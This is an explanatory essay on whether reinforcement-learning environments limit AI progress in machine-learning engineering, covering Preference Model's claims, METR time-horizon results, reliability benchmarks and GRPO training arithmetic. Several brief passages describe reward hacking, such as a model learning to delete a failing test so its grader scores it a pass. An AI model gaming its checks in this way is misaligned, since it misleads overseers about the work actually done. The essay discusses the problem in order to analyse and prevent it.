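# Reinforcement-learning environments as a bottleneck for AI that does machine-learning engineering

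## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to favor what scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it in addition to the older method of training on text. OpenAI began the current wave of reinforcement learning with o1, which it trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the field for an article published by the research group Epoch AI. Developers have since widened the range of tasks and used more computing power for this stage of training.

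A model can only learn through reinforcement learning (RL) if it has a place to act and a task to do there. Engineers have to build both, and together they are called an RL environment. A small industry of start-ups now builds environments for the leading AI companies. Some people in that industry argue that good environments are scarce, and that this shortage is the bottleneck in developing AI that can do machine-learning (ML) engineering, the work of building AI models.

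### The training loop

Suppose a small software project contains a function that divides a table of data into two parts, one for training a model and one for testing it. A bug in the function puts some rows in both parts, so the model will be tested on some of the data it was trained on. One of the project's ten automated tests fails because of the bug. A language model is told to fix the function so that all ten pass. It opens the file, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes a few lines, runs the tests again and stops. A separate program then runs the tests one last time and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fail.

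The *environment* here is the simulated workplace, consisting of the project's files, the command line and editor, the computing budget, and the rules that determine what each action does. A *task* is one assignment in it, made up of an instruction, a starting state (the project with the bug in place) and a grader. The *grader*, or reward function, is the program that scores the result. Where no simple program can judge the work, developers often have a second language model mark it against a written list of criteria. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one complete run from instruction to score. Barber and Denain also use bug repair as their first example, and compare it to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test whose graders check that the broken tests now pass and that the tests that passed before still do.

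One attempt teaches little, so the model makes several at the same task, from a few to hundreds according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If three of eight attempts at the repair succeed, the pass rate is three in eight. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the steps taken in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the five failed ones less probable. The updated model moves on to other tasks, and the cycle repeats. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in a textbook on training language models, describes the same loop for a related technique in which a model of human preferences does the grading. With that technique, the cycle often runs through thousands or millions of batches.

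Nobody shows the model a correct repair during this loop. The model learns only from scores on its own behaviour, so what it learns depends heavily on the grader. If deleting the failing test earns a score of 1, training will make deletion more probable, just as it would a real repair. Getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

The bug repair is also a *verifiable task*, one whose success a program can check using few resources. Some other ML work is verifiable too, such as speeding up a piece of code, where a program can time the code before and after a model changes it and confirm that the output is the same. But there is no quick way to check whether a research idea deserved a month of an engineer's time, and the engineer may not know until the month is over.

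### Environment and task in formal terms

Researchers have a notation for the split between the workplace and the assignment. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of over 2,000 publications on reinforcement-learning environments, write the environment as a triple

E = ⟨S, A, P⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions open to the model, and P the transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the example, S covers everything the project's files and running programs could contain, A covers edits and commands, and P is whatever the operating system and the programming language do in response. The task is a separate object,

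T = ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩

with R the reward function, ρ₀ the distribution of starting states, γ a discount factor that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, and H the horizon, the point at which the attempt ends.

The split makes it possible to vary one part of a task at a time. Changing R while keeping E turns the same project into a new task, such as making the function run twice as fast, with a grader that times it. Changing E while keeping the instruction, for example by moving the project to an unfamiliar operating system or an older version of a library, tests whether the model's skill survives a change of surroundings. Both kinds of variation matter to an argument about brittle models.

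Usage outside such surveys is looser. In traditional reinforcement-learning theory, the word "environment" also includes the reward function and the starting states. Barber and Denain found that some practitioners use it to mean a single software container holding one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, since setting up another copy of a project takes little effort. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much training material exists. When a company says that environments are lacking, it nearly always means the whole package, including tasks and graders, because even a realistic simulated workplace is no help in training a model if it has no gradable tasks.

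### Preference Model's version

*Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026), a job advert that the San Francisco start-up Preference Model posted on 27 April, states the argument most compactly. "Existing frontier models are brittle when applied to real-world ML tasks," the company wrote, referring to the most capable models of the day. It gave this explanation: "The present bottleneck is the lack of high-quality RL training environments." It proposed building environments as complex as real work, with diverse tasks and robust reward functions.

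ML engineering means building, training, debugging, speeding up and evaluating machine-learning models, along with the code and data around them. The skills the company sought in applicants give an idea of the range. It wanted people who understand how a transformer, the neural-network design underlying current language models, works internally, and who know how to train one and run it for users. It also wanted people who can write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on specialised chips. It expected applicants to turn what they had read in research papers into problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Its stated goal was "to automate machine learning".

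On the same day, Preference Model posted *Software Engineer, RL Environments* (2026), which repeats and strengthens the statement. The company wrote that frontier models still fail at long research projects, at designing systems under constraints, and at step-by-step debugging in unfamiliar surroundings. It then wrote, "The bottleneck isn't compute; it's training data." That is a much stronger claim than saying environments are useful or hard to get, because it ranks them above computing power, the input on which AI companies spend the most.

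Neither advert contains any evidence, such as a test result, a worked example of a failure, or a comparison of what a million dollars buys in environments and in chips. Job adverts seldom include such things, so the omission doesn't count against the company, but support for the argument has to come from elsewhere. Preference Model also has an interest in the argument, since it sells the remedy it recommends. Its claims still carry some weight, because a firm that builds tasks for frontier models and watches them fail is well placed to know where they fail. It may also be unable to publish what it sees.

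On its website, Preference Model attributes the problem to the training distribution (the range of tasks and situations a model met in training), because many of the things people want from models lie outside it. The April adverts leave out this step in the argument. Practice on realistic work is the obvious cure if models are brittle because real ML work is unlike anything they have practised, but it may not be if they are brittle for some other reason.

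By 23 June 2026, when the company posted Preference Model's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), its description of itself no longer mentioned brittleness or the bottleneck. It called itself a "superintelligence data research company" and said the biggest problem with current AI is that it does not always do what people intend, sometimes because it lacks the ability and sometimes because it is misaligned, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its developers wanted. The company attributed both failings to training objectives. It also reported that it had built environments for several frontier labs over the previous year. It kept the newer description when it came out of stealth on 7 October with $16 million in funding, according to a law firm's notice reproduced in Simplify's *Preference Model*, a job-board profile. At the same time it released Karotte, a free software framework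 meant to prevent reward hacking.

The product hardly changed between April and June, and the new recruits were still to teach models the work of an ML engineer or researcher. But the company's diagnosis shifted from a *lack* of environments to a fault in training objectives. More environments would ease a shortage, but they would make the second problem worse if their graders also rewarded the wrong things. The company's thinking had allowed for both problems all along. In an undated advert, *RL Environment Reviewer*, Preference Model warned that a task with a weak grader is worse than no task at all, because it teaches the model to hack. Still, the company stopped leading with the April sentence within two months, which matters to anyone quoting it as the company's settled view.

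### Others who make the claim

Others share Preference Model's view, although most of them claim less. Mascorro and Casado (2026), in *Investing in Deeptune*, wrote that the limiting factor for models that use tools and run code is "no longer just pretraining data" but the environments in which they learn, and the quality of those environments. Both write for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had invested in Deeptune, a seller of environments. The firm also led Preference Model's funding round and lists that investment on its site, so it profits if AI companies come to believe the argument.

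Mascorro and Casado do at least cite results, reporting that Deeptune's environments are already leading to improvements on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, and Terminal-Bench, a test of working at the command line. They add that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75%, against a human baseline of 72.36%. But they do not show how much of those scores came from environments rather than from larger models or more computing power, and operating desktop software is quite different from debugging a training run. They also describe the production of training data as "increasingly, a compute problem", which is hard to reconcile with Preference Model's insistence that compute is not the constraint.

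Barber and Denain are less obviously interested parties, though some of the people they interviewed build environments for a living. They call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck" because, without varied, high-quality tasks, a developer that puts more computing power into reinforcement learning risks wasting much of it. They also cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. Both claims are weaker than Preference Model's "the present bottleneck" because they allow for other constraints that matter as much.

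Some investors disagree. Zhan, a partner at Striker Venture Partners, agreed in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that frontier labs are budgeting billions for environments and that many start-ups are racing to supply them. But he considers environments that people design to be "gameable by construction", because they encode human opinions rather than measurements. He expects the lasting signal to come from the physical world, for instance from laboratories that make and test new materials. His objection is weaker for ML engineering than for most office work, because a program's speed and a trained model's error rate on unseen data are already measurements, although a model may still find a way to cheat the measurement.

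### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on four claims:

1. Frontier models are brittle on real machine-learning work.
2. Training on suitable environments would cure this.
3. Such environments are scarce.
4. This scarcity limits progress more than any other input does.

"Brittle" needs a stricter definition than the adverts give it. A brittle model can succeed at a task but fails when the wording or surroundings change in ways that a competent engineer would handle. Of the failures Preference Model lists, debugging in unfamiliar surroundings fits this definition well. Failure at long research projects may not, because a model that has never managed one is unable to do the task rather than brittle at it, and inability could need a different remedy. The claim dates from April 2026, when "existing" models meant roughly the generation of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A newer model might be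 brittle in different ways or in fewer.

The claim about a cure depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Suppose a developer trains a model on five hundred ML tasks and it then does well on them. That could happen whether or not the argument is right, because an employer's problem will not be among those tasks. To support the claim, the model would have to improve on work that differs from the training tasks in the way real jobs differ from one another.

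Whether environments are scarce depends almost entirely on what counts as "suitable". Zhan describes a crowded field of suppliers and Preference Model describes a shortage, and both can be right if much of what the suppliers produce is poor. A shortage also may not last. Preference Model is one small company among many, and in the reviewer advert it expected to go from hundreds of tasks a month to thousands.

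A reader can accept all of this and still reject the fourth premise. A bottleneck is the input that would raise progress most if it alone were increased, and an input can be scarce, expensive and useful without being the bottleneck. The comparison also needs a common unit, because ten per cent more environments might improve a model more than ten per cent more computing power, even if a dollar spent on chips improves it more than a dollar spent on environments, or the reverse. If Barber and Denain are right that computing power is wasted without good tasks, the value of each depends on how much of the other a developer already has, and the bottleneck may differ between companies.

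## Are frontier models brittle at machine-learning work?

A model can fail at an ML task because it is brittle, lacks the ability altogether, succeeds or fails at random, or writes working code for a bad idea. The rest of Preference Model's argument depends on which kind of failure is common.

### Telling brittleness from other failures

Suppose a developer makes four versions of the bug-repair task described earlier, in which a function lets training data leak into the test data. Version A is the original. Version B has different file and function names, version C depends on an older release of the data library, and version D sits inside a company's in-house framework. The fault is the same in all four, and a competent engineer would find it in any of them. A model then makes eight attempts at each version.

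Suppose a model attempts four versions of a task, A to D, eight times each. A brittle model passes every attempt at A and B and none at C and D, while an unreliable model passes four of eight at every version. Language models choose each word partly by chance, so the same model can choose a good approach in one attempt and a bad one in the next, even on the same version. Both models pass 16 of 32 attempts, so a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that reports only the average would give them the same score.

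A model that lacks the ability fails every attempt at every version of a task. An example would be a model that has never written a correct, fast kernel for a newly released chip, however clearly the instruction describes the chip. A data leak would be a poor example because it is too easy for current models.

Weak judgement may not affect pass rates. Suppose a model runs a dozen small experiments on a new training method, sees accuracy rise by 0.3 points in one of them, and recommends spending a month's computing budget on the method. Its code runs correctly every time. An experienced researcher would suspect noise, but no automatic test would catch the mistake.

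An unreliable model is still useful when a program can check its results. If the model's pass rate is 50%, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, which the program can identify. Repeated attempts don't help the brittle model on version D, because its pass rate there is zero. They also don't help with judgement, because no program can check which recommendation is best.

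### METR's update of November 2026

The most quoted measurements of what AI models can do in software and ML work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

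METR's unit is the *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to each model's results. With t for the human time, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

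where p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so a model with a horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours. It does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything an expert does in that time.

By early 2026, METR's older tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. Most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she had expected the longest horizon to grow from about five hours, for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 came out two and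 a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called the benchmark "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models pass so many of its tasks that it can barely rank them.

The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Time horizons have continued to grow exponentially, with a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Cotra says they doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

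Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how METR measures the time a task takes humans. METR averages the successful human attempts, which ignores the people who failed, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

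Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for a model at all. Across 26 models and 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, while elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

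Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a general lack of ability at technical work. We can infer much less from it about brittleness, because a horizon is an average over different tasks. A model fails half of the tasks at its horizon, and the curve doesn't show whether those failures are random or concentrated in the tasks that least resemble its training.

### Machine-learning tasks with a measurable result

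METR's suite covers software in general. For ML engineering, the late-2026 evidence is strongest on tasks with a numerical result, such as a training time or an error rate, and the models do well on these.

One such task is NanoGPT speedrunning, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Competitors have to understand a training program, change it, and tell a real gain from a lucky run, which is a fair sample of an ML engineer's work. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it relied mainly on a version of this task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. METR (2026) described the model as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 [another Anthropic model] on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

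A second ML task comes from a pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training on new data. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment measures a person and a model together, so the person may have corrected mistakes that would have made the model fail on its own. The result still bears on whether Preference Model's claim is current, because Opus 4.6 belongs to the generation that the April adverts called brittle, and within months a newer model had nearly halved the time people needed for a realistic ML job.

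Results on WeirdML are less encouraging for the models. This benchmark gives them unusual ML problems, which they solve by writing code to train a small model. Because the problems are unfamiliar, WeirdML comes closer than most benchmarks to testing brittleness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but found none on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on WeirdML's format, in which models have no external tools. The result is what one would expect if models improve fastest on what they practise. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison, too few to rule out an undetected speed-up.

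Even so, WeirdML scores have risen. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results from June 2023 to February 2026 into horizons and finds that a single growth curve fits them well. Its human times are language models' guesses at how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help, and nobody has checked them against real researchers. METR instead timed experienced contractors, some of whom could use language models on tasks from RE-Bench, its research-engineering benchmark. The two sets of horizons are therefore not comparable, although their growth rates may be.

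### Judgement

The update also includes tests of judgement, which earlier versions of METR's plot hardly measured. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff do this work themselves, and much of it is ML engineering. A design can follow every formal instruction and still be worthless if it measures nothing that matters, is easy to cheat on or fails to separate strong models from weak ones.

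METR's staff considered none of the AI-written designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Secondary accounts differ on whether any counted as useful, so "few or none" is a safer summary. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Philosophy is remote from ML engineering, but the test isolates the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one when no program can check the answer.

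The models' weak judgement may well be connected to how they are trained. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains on verifiable tasks in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the same account, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

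This result is awkward for Preference Model's argument. The models that designed poor evaluations showed poor judgement rather than trouble with an unfamiliar library or a reworded instruction, and experts found their work useless. Poor judgement is a real weakness in ML work, and the company could fairly attribute it to a lack of suitable training. But to train it out, a developer would need a grader that shares the experts' taste, and more environments of the familiar kind, with automatic tests, would not provide one.

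### Floor and ceiling

Random unreliability needs a different measurement, because a model that succeeds 97% of the time looks almost perfect on a standard benchmark. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) set out to measure what they call the reliability floor, as opposed to the capability ceiling. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, clause order or picture but keep the logic and difficulty the same.

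Eighteen models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that one answer drawn at random is right is c/6, the usual benchmark score. The chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A family's reliability score is the product of this quantity over its four questions. It is a harsh measure. A model that gives 24 right answers out of 24 scores 1 for the family, and a single slip reduces that to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or one third.

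The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. In every family of questions, they gave at least one right answer in 16 tries. When all 16 answers in a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for at least one right answer and the score for all 16 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

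The errors cluster in certain questions, and the model gets most of the others right every time. If every answer independently had a 3% risk of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61), but the actual figure is nearly 86%. Some of the clustering comes from images, since mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. The score for a whole family therefore mixes unreliability, sensitivity to small changes and a specific weakness in visual perception.

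The exam also makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it at least once. On the original questions in the final set, individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time, even though the team had already dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. No comparable figure exists for one person answering the same question and its variants 16 times.

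Most ML engineering involves text and code, so a weakness in counting mugs matters little, though a model may occasionally misread a chart of a training run. The questions also allow no tools and need only one reply, and the team left longer agent work, where small error rates could matter more, out of its scope. A model that got each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time would finish without an error only 61% of the time. Real agents can run a test, notice a mistake and go back, so the true figure should be higher. Still, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. The models it described are now well over a year old, but the observation shows how unreliability in small steps can look like inability at a long task.

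### Benchmarks and daily work

All of these tests use tasks with a clear instruction and a gradable result, and real work often has neither. Critics have pressed this weakness hard. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring selects for "cut and dry" tasks and against the mess of a real job. An older example comes from SWE-bench, the bug-repair test mentioned in the previous section. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's findings, reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, because of poor quality or because they broke a project's conventions.

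Companies' records of their own work avoid this problem, and OpenAI has published the most detailed ones. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers where the performance of OpenAI's coding agents remains uneven.

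Agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model for its users, though both are ordinary ML engineering. Poor feedback is unlikely to fully explain the inference failures, because a program can measure whether inference code is fast and whether its output is correct. The inference tasks may be harder, or OpenAI's inference software may be so unlike anything in the training distribution that skills learned on public code don't carry over, which would be brittleness in the strict sense. We can't tell which explanation is right from success rates alone.

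Naam uses the data from OpenAI, and similar data from Google, to compare benchmarks with daily work at a stricter standard of 80% success. From benchmarks, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes in real use. When he compares each company's own models with their estimated benchmark horizons, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

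The 12-minute figure is consistent with an intern that handles work of a few days, because the two describe different points on one curve. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's 46% success at roughly three hours and 80% at 12 minutes gives an exponent β of about 0.57. At that value, doubling the length of a task lowers the chance of success from 50% to only about 40%. Because success declines so slowly, a model will sometimes finish a very long task and still fail one in five short ones. This is a rough calculation from two published points, but it suggests that length is a poor guide to whether a model will fail in daily use, and that the kind of task and chance matter a great deal.

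Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap, for reasons he partly discusses himself. His benchmark figures are estimates of METR's horizons, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Real requests may also include impossible tasks, which lower success rates at work but are rare in benchmarks whose makers have checked that each task has a solution. His data also include little about Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work and may be ahead.

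In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An AI system completed the rest, roughly one change in eight, alone. "Steer" could cover anything from a one-line correction to a full redesign. The figure also gives almost no indication of why engineers step in. The model may have misunderstood an unfamiliar system, made a careless slip, or received a request that left out something only a colleague would know.

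METR has responded to the criticism that its tests are too tidy by changing them. Its new suite has longer and more open tasks, and its researchers now grade some of the work themselves, as an employer would. This brings the tests closer to real work but makes them less precise. As Cotra pointed out, there are fewer long tasks, and the time a human would need for them is more often a guess. A researcher's opinion of a design is also harder to reproduce than a test result. The new results largely support the criticism, since models did worst where METR moved furthest from automatic grading.

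### The premise in December 2026

The three failures that Preference Model listed in April do not all describe current models equally well. Its claim about long research projects is out of date if it means that models cannot do them. OpenAI's intern completes some well-defined tasks that take several days, and METR's horizons have risen severalfold since the spring. Models are still unreliable, though, and show poor judgement when a project has no clear goal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI has sped up research at Anthropic despite these weaknesses.

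Designing systems under constraints has held up better as an example. OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex inference coding comes from this kind of work, in which an engineer trades speed against memory and cost inside a large existing system. It is the best late-2026 evidence that frontier models still fail often at a central part of ML engineering, although brittleness is only one possible cause of the failures.

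Debugging in unfamiliar surroundings is the clearest case of brittleness on the list, but it has the least evidence. WeirdML, which uses unusual problems, and Humanity's First Exam, which uses controlled variants, come close to testing it, but neither changes the surroundings of a real ML job while keeping its difficulty fixed. A lab could do this cheaply by taking debugging tasks that a model passes every time, moving them to older libraries and in-house frameworks, and comparing the pass rates. A sharp drop would establish the strict form of the premise if human engineers did not slow down as much.

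Until someone publishes such a result, the premise is defensible only in a narrower form than the April sentence. Frontier models are strong at ML tasks with a clear goal and a measurable result, uneven across kinds of ML work, and poor at deciding what is worth doing. Environments with automatic graders could plausibly help with the unevenness. It is much less clear that they would help with poor judgement, because someone would first have to find a way to score it.

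## How a model learns from graded attempts, and when a task teaches nothing

Environments improve a model only if the training algorithm can use their scores to make useful changes to the model's weights. It can't do this when the model always fails a task or always passes it, however realistic or expensive the task is. A developer therefore needs tasks that its current model solves some of the time, and a supply of these is much harder to maintain than a supply of tasks in general.

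### From scores to changes in the model

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant of it. "Policy" is the technical word for the model in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second large model to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Otherwise it follows the training loop described earlier, with a rule for how strongly each attempt should count. Once the grader has given a group of G attempts the scores r₁ to r_G (DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question), the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each one:

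A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to its size.

An attempt is a long string of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and the model gives each token a probability. Leaving out some safeguards, the change in the weights is proportional to

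Σ A_i ∇ log π(attempt i)

where π(attempt i) is the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempt i, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. One safeguard, clipping, stops the push on a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction. With the usual setting, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one update, according to *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Large changes in behaviour therefore take many rounds.

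In the bug-repair example, where three of eight attempts succeeded, the mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77.

A harder task gives a more lopsided result. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The success gets (1 − 0.016) / 0.124 ≈ +7.9, and each failure gets (0 − 0.016) / 0.124 ≈ −0.13. The 63 small negative numbers cancel the large positive one, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shortcut for pass/fail scores, in which a success gets √(failures/successes) and a failure gets −√(successes/failures). In this example, the success gets √63 ≈ 7.9.

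This weighting is useful when a rare success comes from a good idea, because the algorithm strongly reinforces something the model almost never does. But it reinforces a lucky success just as strongly. Wang and colleagues studied models that guess the right answer to a multiple-choice or short-answer question without reasoning their way to it. When they gave every success the same advantage instead, a very small model's average score across eight mathematics tests rose from 34.2% to 36.6%. In ML engineering, a model could get lucky when a training run starts from favourable random numbers and just clears the required accuracy.

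Grading mistakes have a similar effect, and they matter most on hard tasks. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts and the model's true pass rate is 50%, about one in a hundred recorded successes is false. If the true pass rate is 2%, about one in three is false, and each false success gets a very large advantage.

Many ML tasks are scored with a number, such as a program's running time, rather than a pass or a fail. Exact ties are then rare, but dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. If half the attempts produce a program that runs in 100 seconds and the other half one that runs in 101, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for 100 and 200 seconds. Yet a one-second gap may be only timing noise. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Prime Intellect whose training subtracts the group mean but skips the division,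 so small differences in score lead to small changes in the model.

### When every attempt gets the same score

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, whether they all failed or all succeeded, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The task then contributes nothing to the update, although the developer has still paid for the attempts.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate p and the group size G. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one of each, is therefore

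1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts produces no signal about six times in seven. A group of 64 produces a signal nearly three times in four, but uses eight times as much computing power.

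Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. If a share p of a group succeeds, the average size of its advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for an even split and only about 0.25 for one success in 64. The total push is therefore greatest when the model succeeds half the time, and it shrinks as the success rate nears 0 or 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this decline for the algorithm as a whole.

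### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

People who build environments follow rules of thumb that agree fairly well with this arithmetic. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero can mean that a task is impossible or only that it is hard, because a model with a true pass rate of 2% will still fail 64 attempts in a row 27% of the time. One founder therefore wanted proof that a person who hadn't seen the answer could solve such a task.

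A set of tasks also needs a spread of difficulties. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model learns from the easier tasks first, and can then start to solve some of the tasks at 0%. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, a developer might drop it, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and a harder task would make better use of the same computing power. The table does not explain that threshold, since a task at 70% gives a mixed group as often as one at 30%.

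Developers differ on the exact limits. *LiteResearcher* (2026), on training models to do web research, keeps questions that the model answers correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, and measures the pass rate again before each stage of training. *ProgAgent* (2026) requires a pass rate above zero and below 80% at each of a task's four sizes, which removed 35 of 250 candidates. Senghaas and colleagues sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools during training, and never reused a problem that the model had solved on every attempt.

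Few tasks can survive such a filter in software engineering, the closest well-studied field to ML engineering. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began with 36,884 coding tasks. They removed unsuitable and broken ones, had a model try each of the rest four times, and kept those it solved one, two or three times. This left 2,699 tasks, about 7% of the original total. Of the tasks the model tried, it never solved 72.7% and always solved 13.4%. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a similar cut, from 59,136 coding tasks to about 5,000.

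Du and colleagues also tested the filter by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered pools of 951 tasks each. After training on tasks from the chosen range of difficulty, the model solved about 67% of a separate set of tasks, an improvement on its starting score, while training on a random sample of unfiltered tasks produced no net improvement. This is the most direct evidence here that a developer can have many working tasks but too few useful ones.

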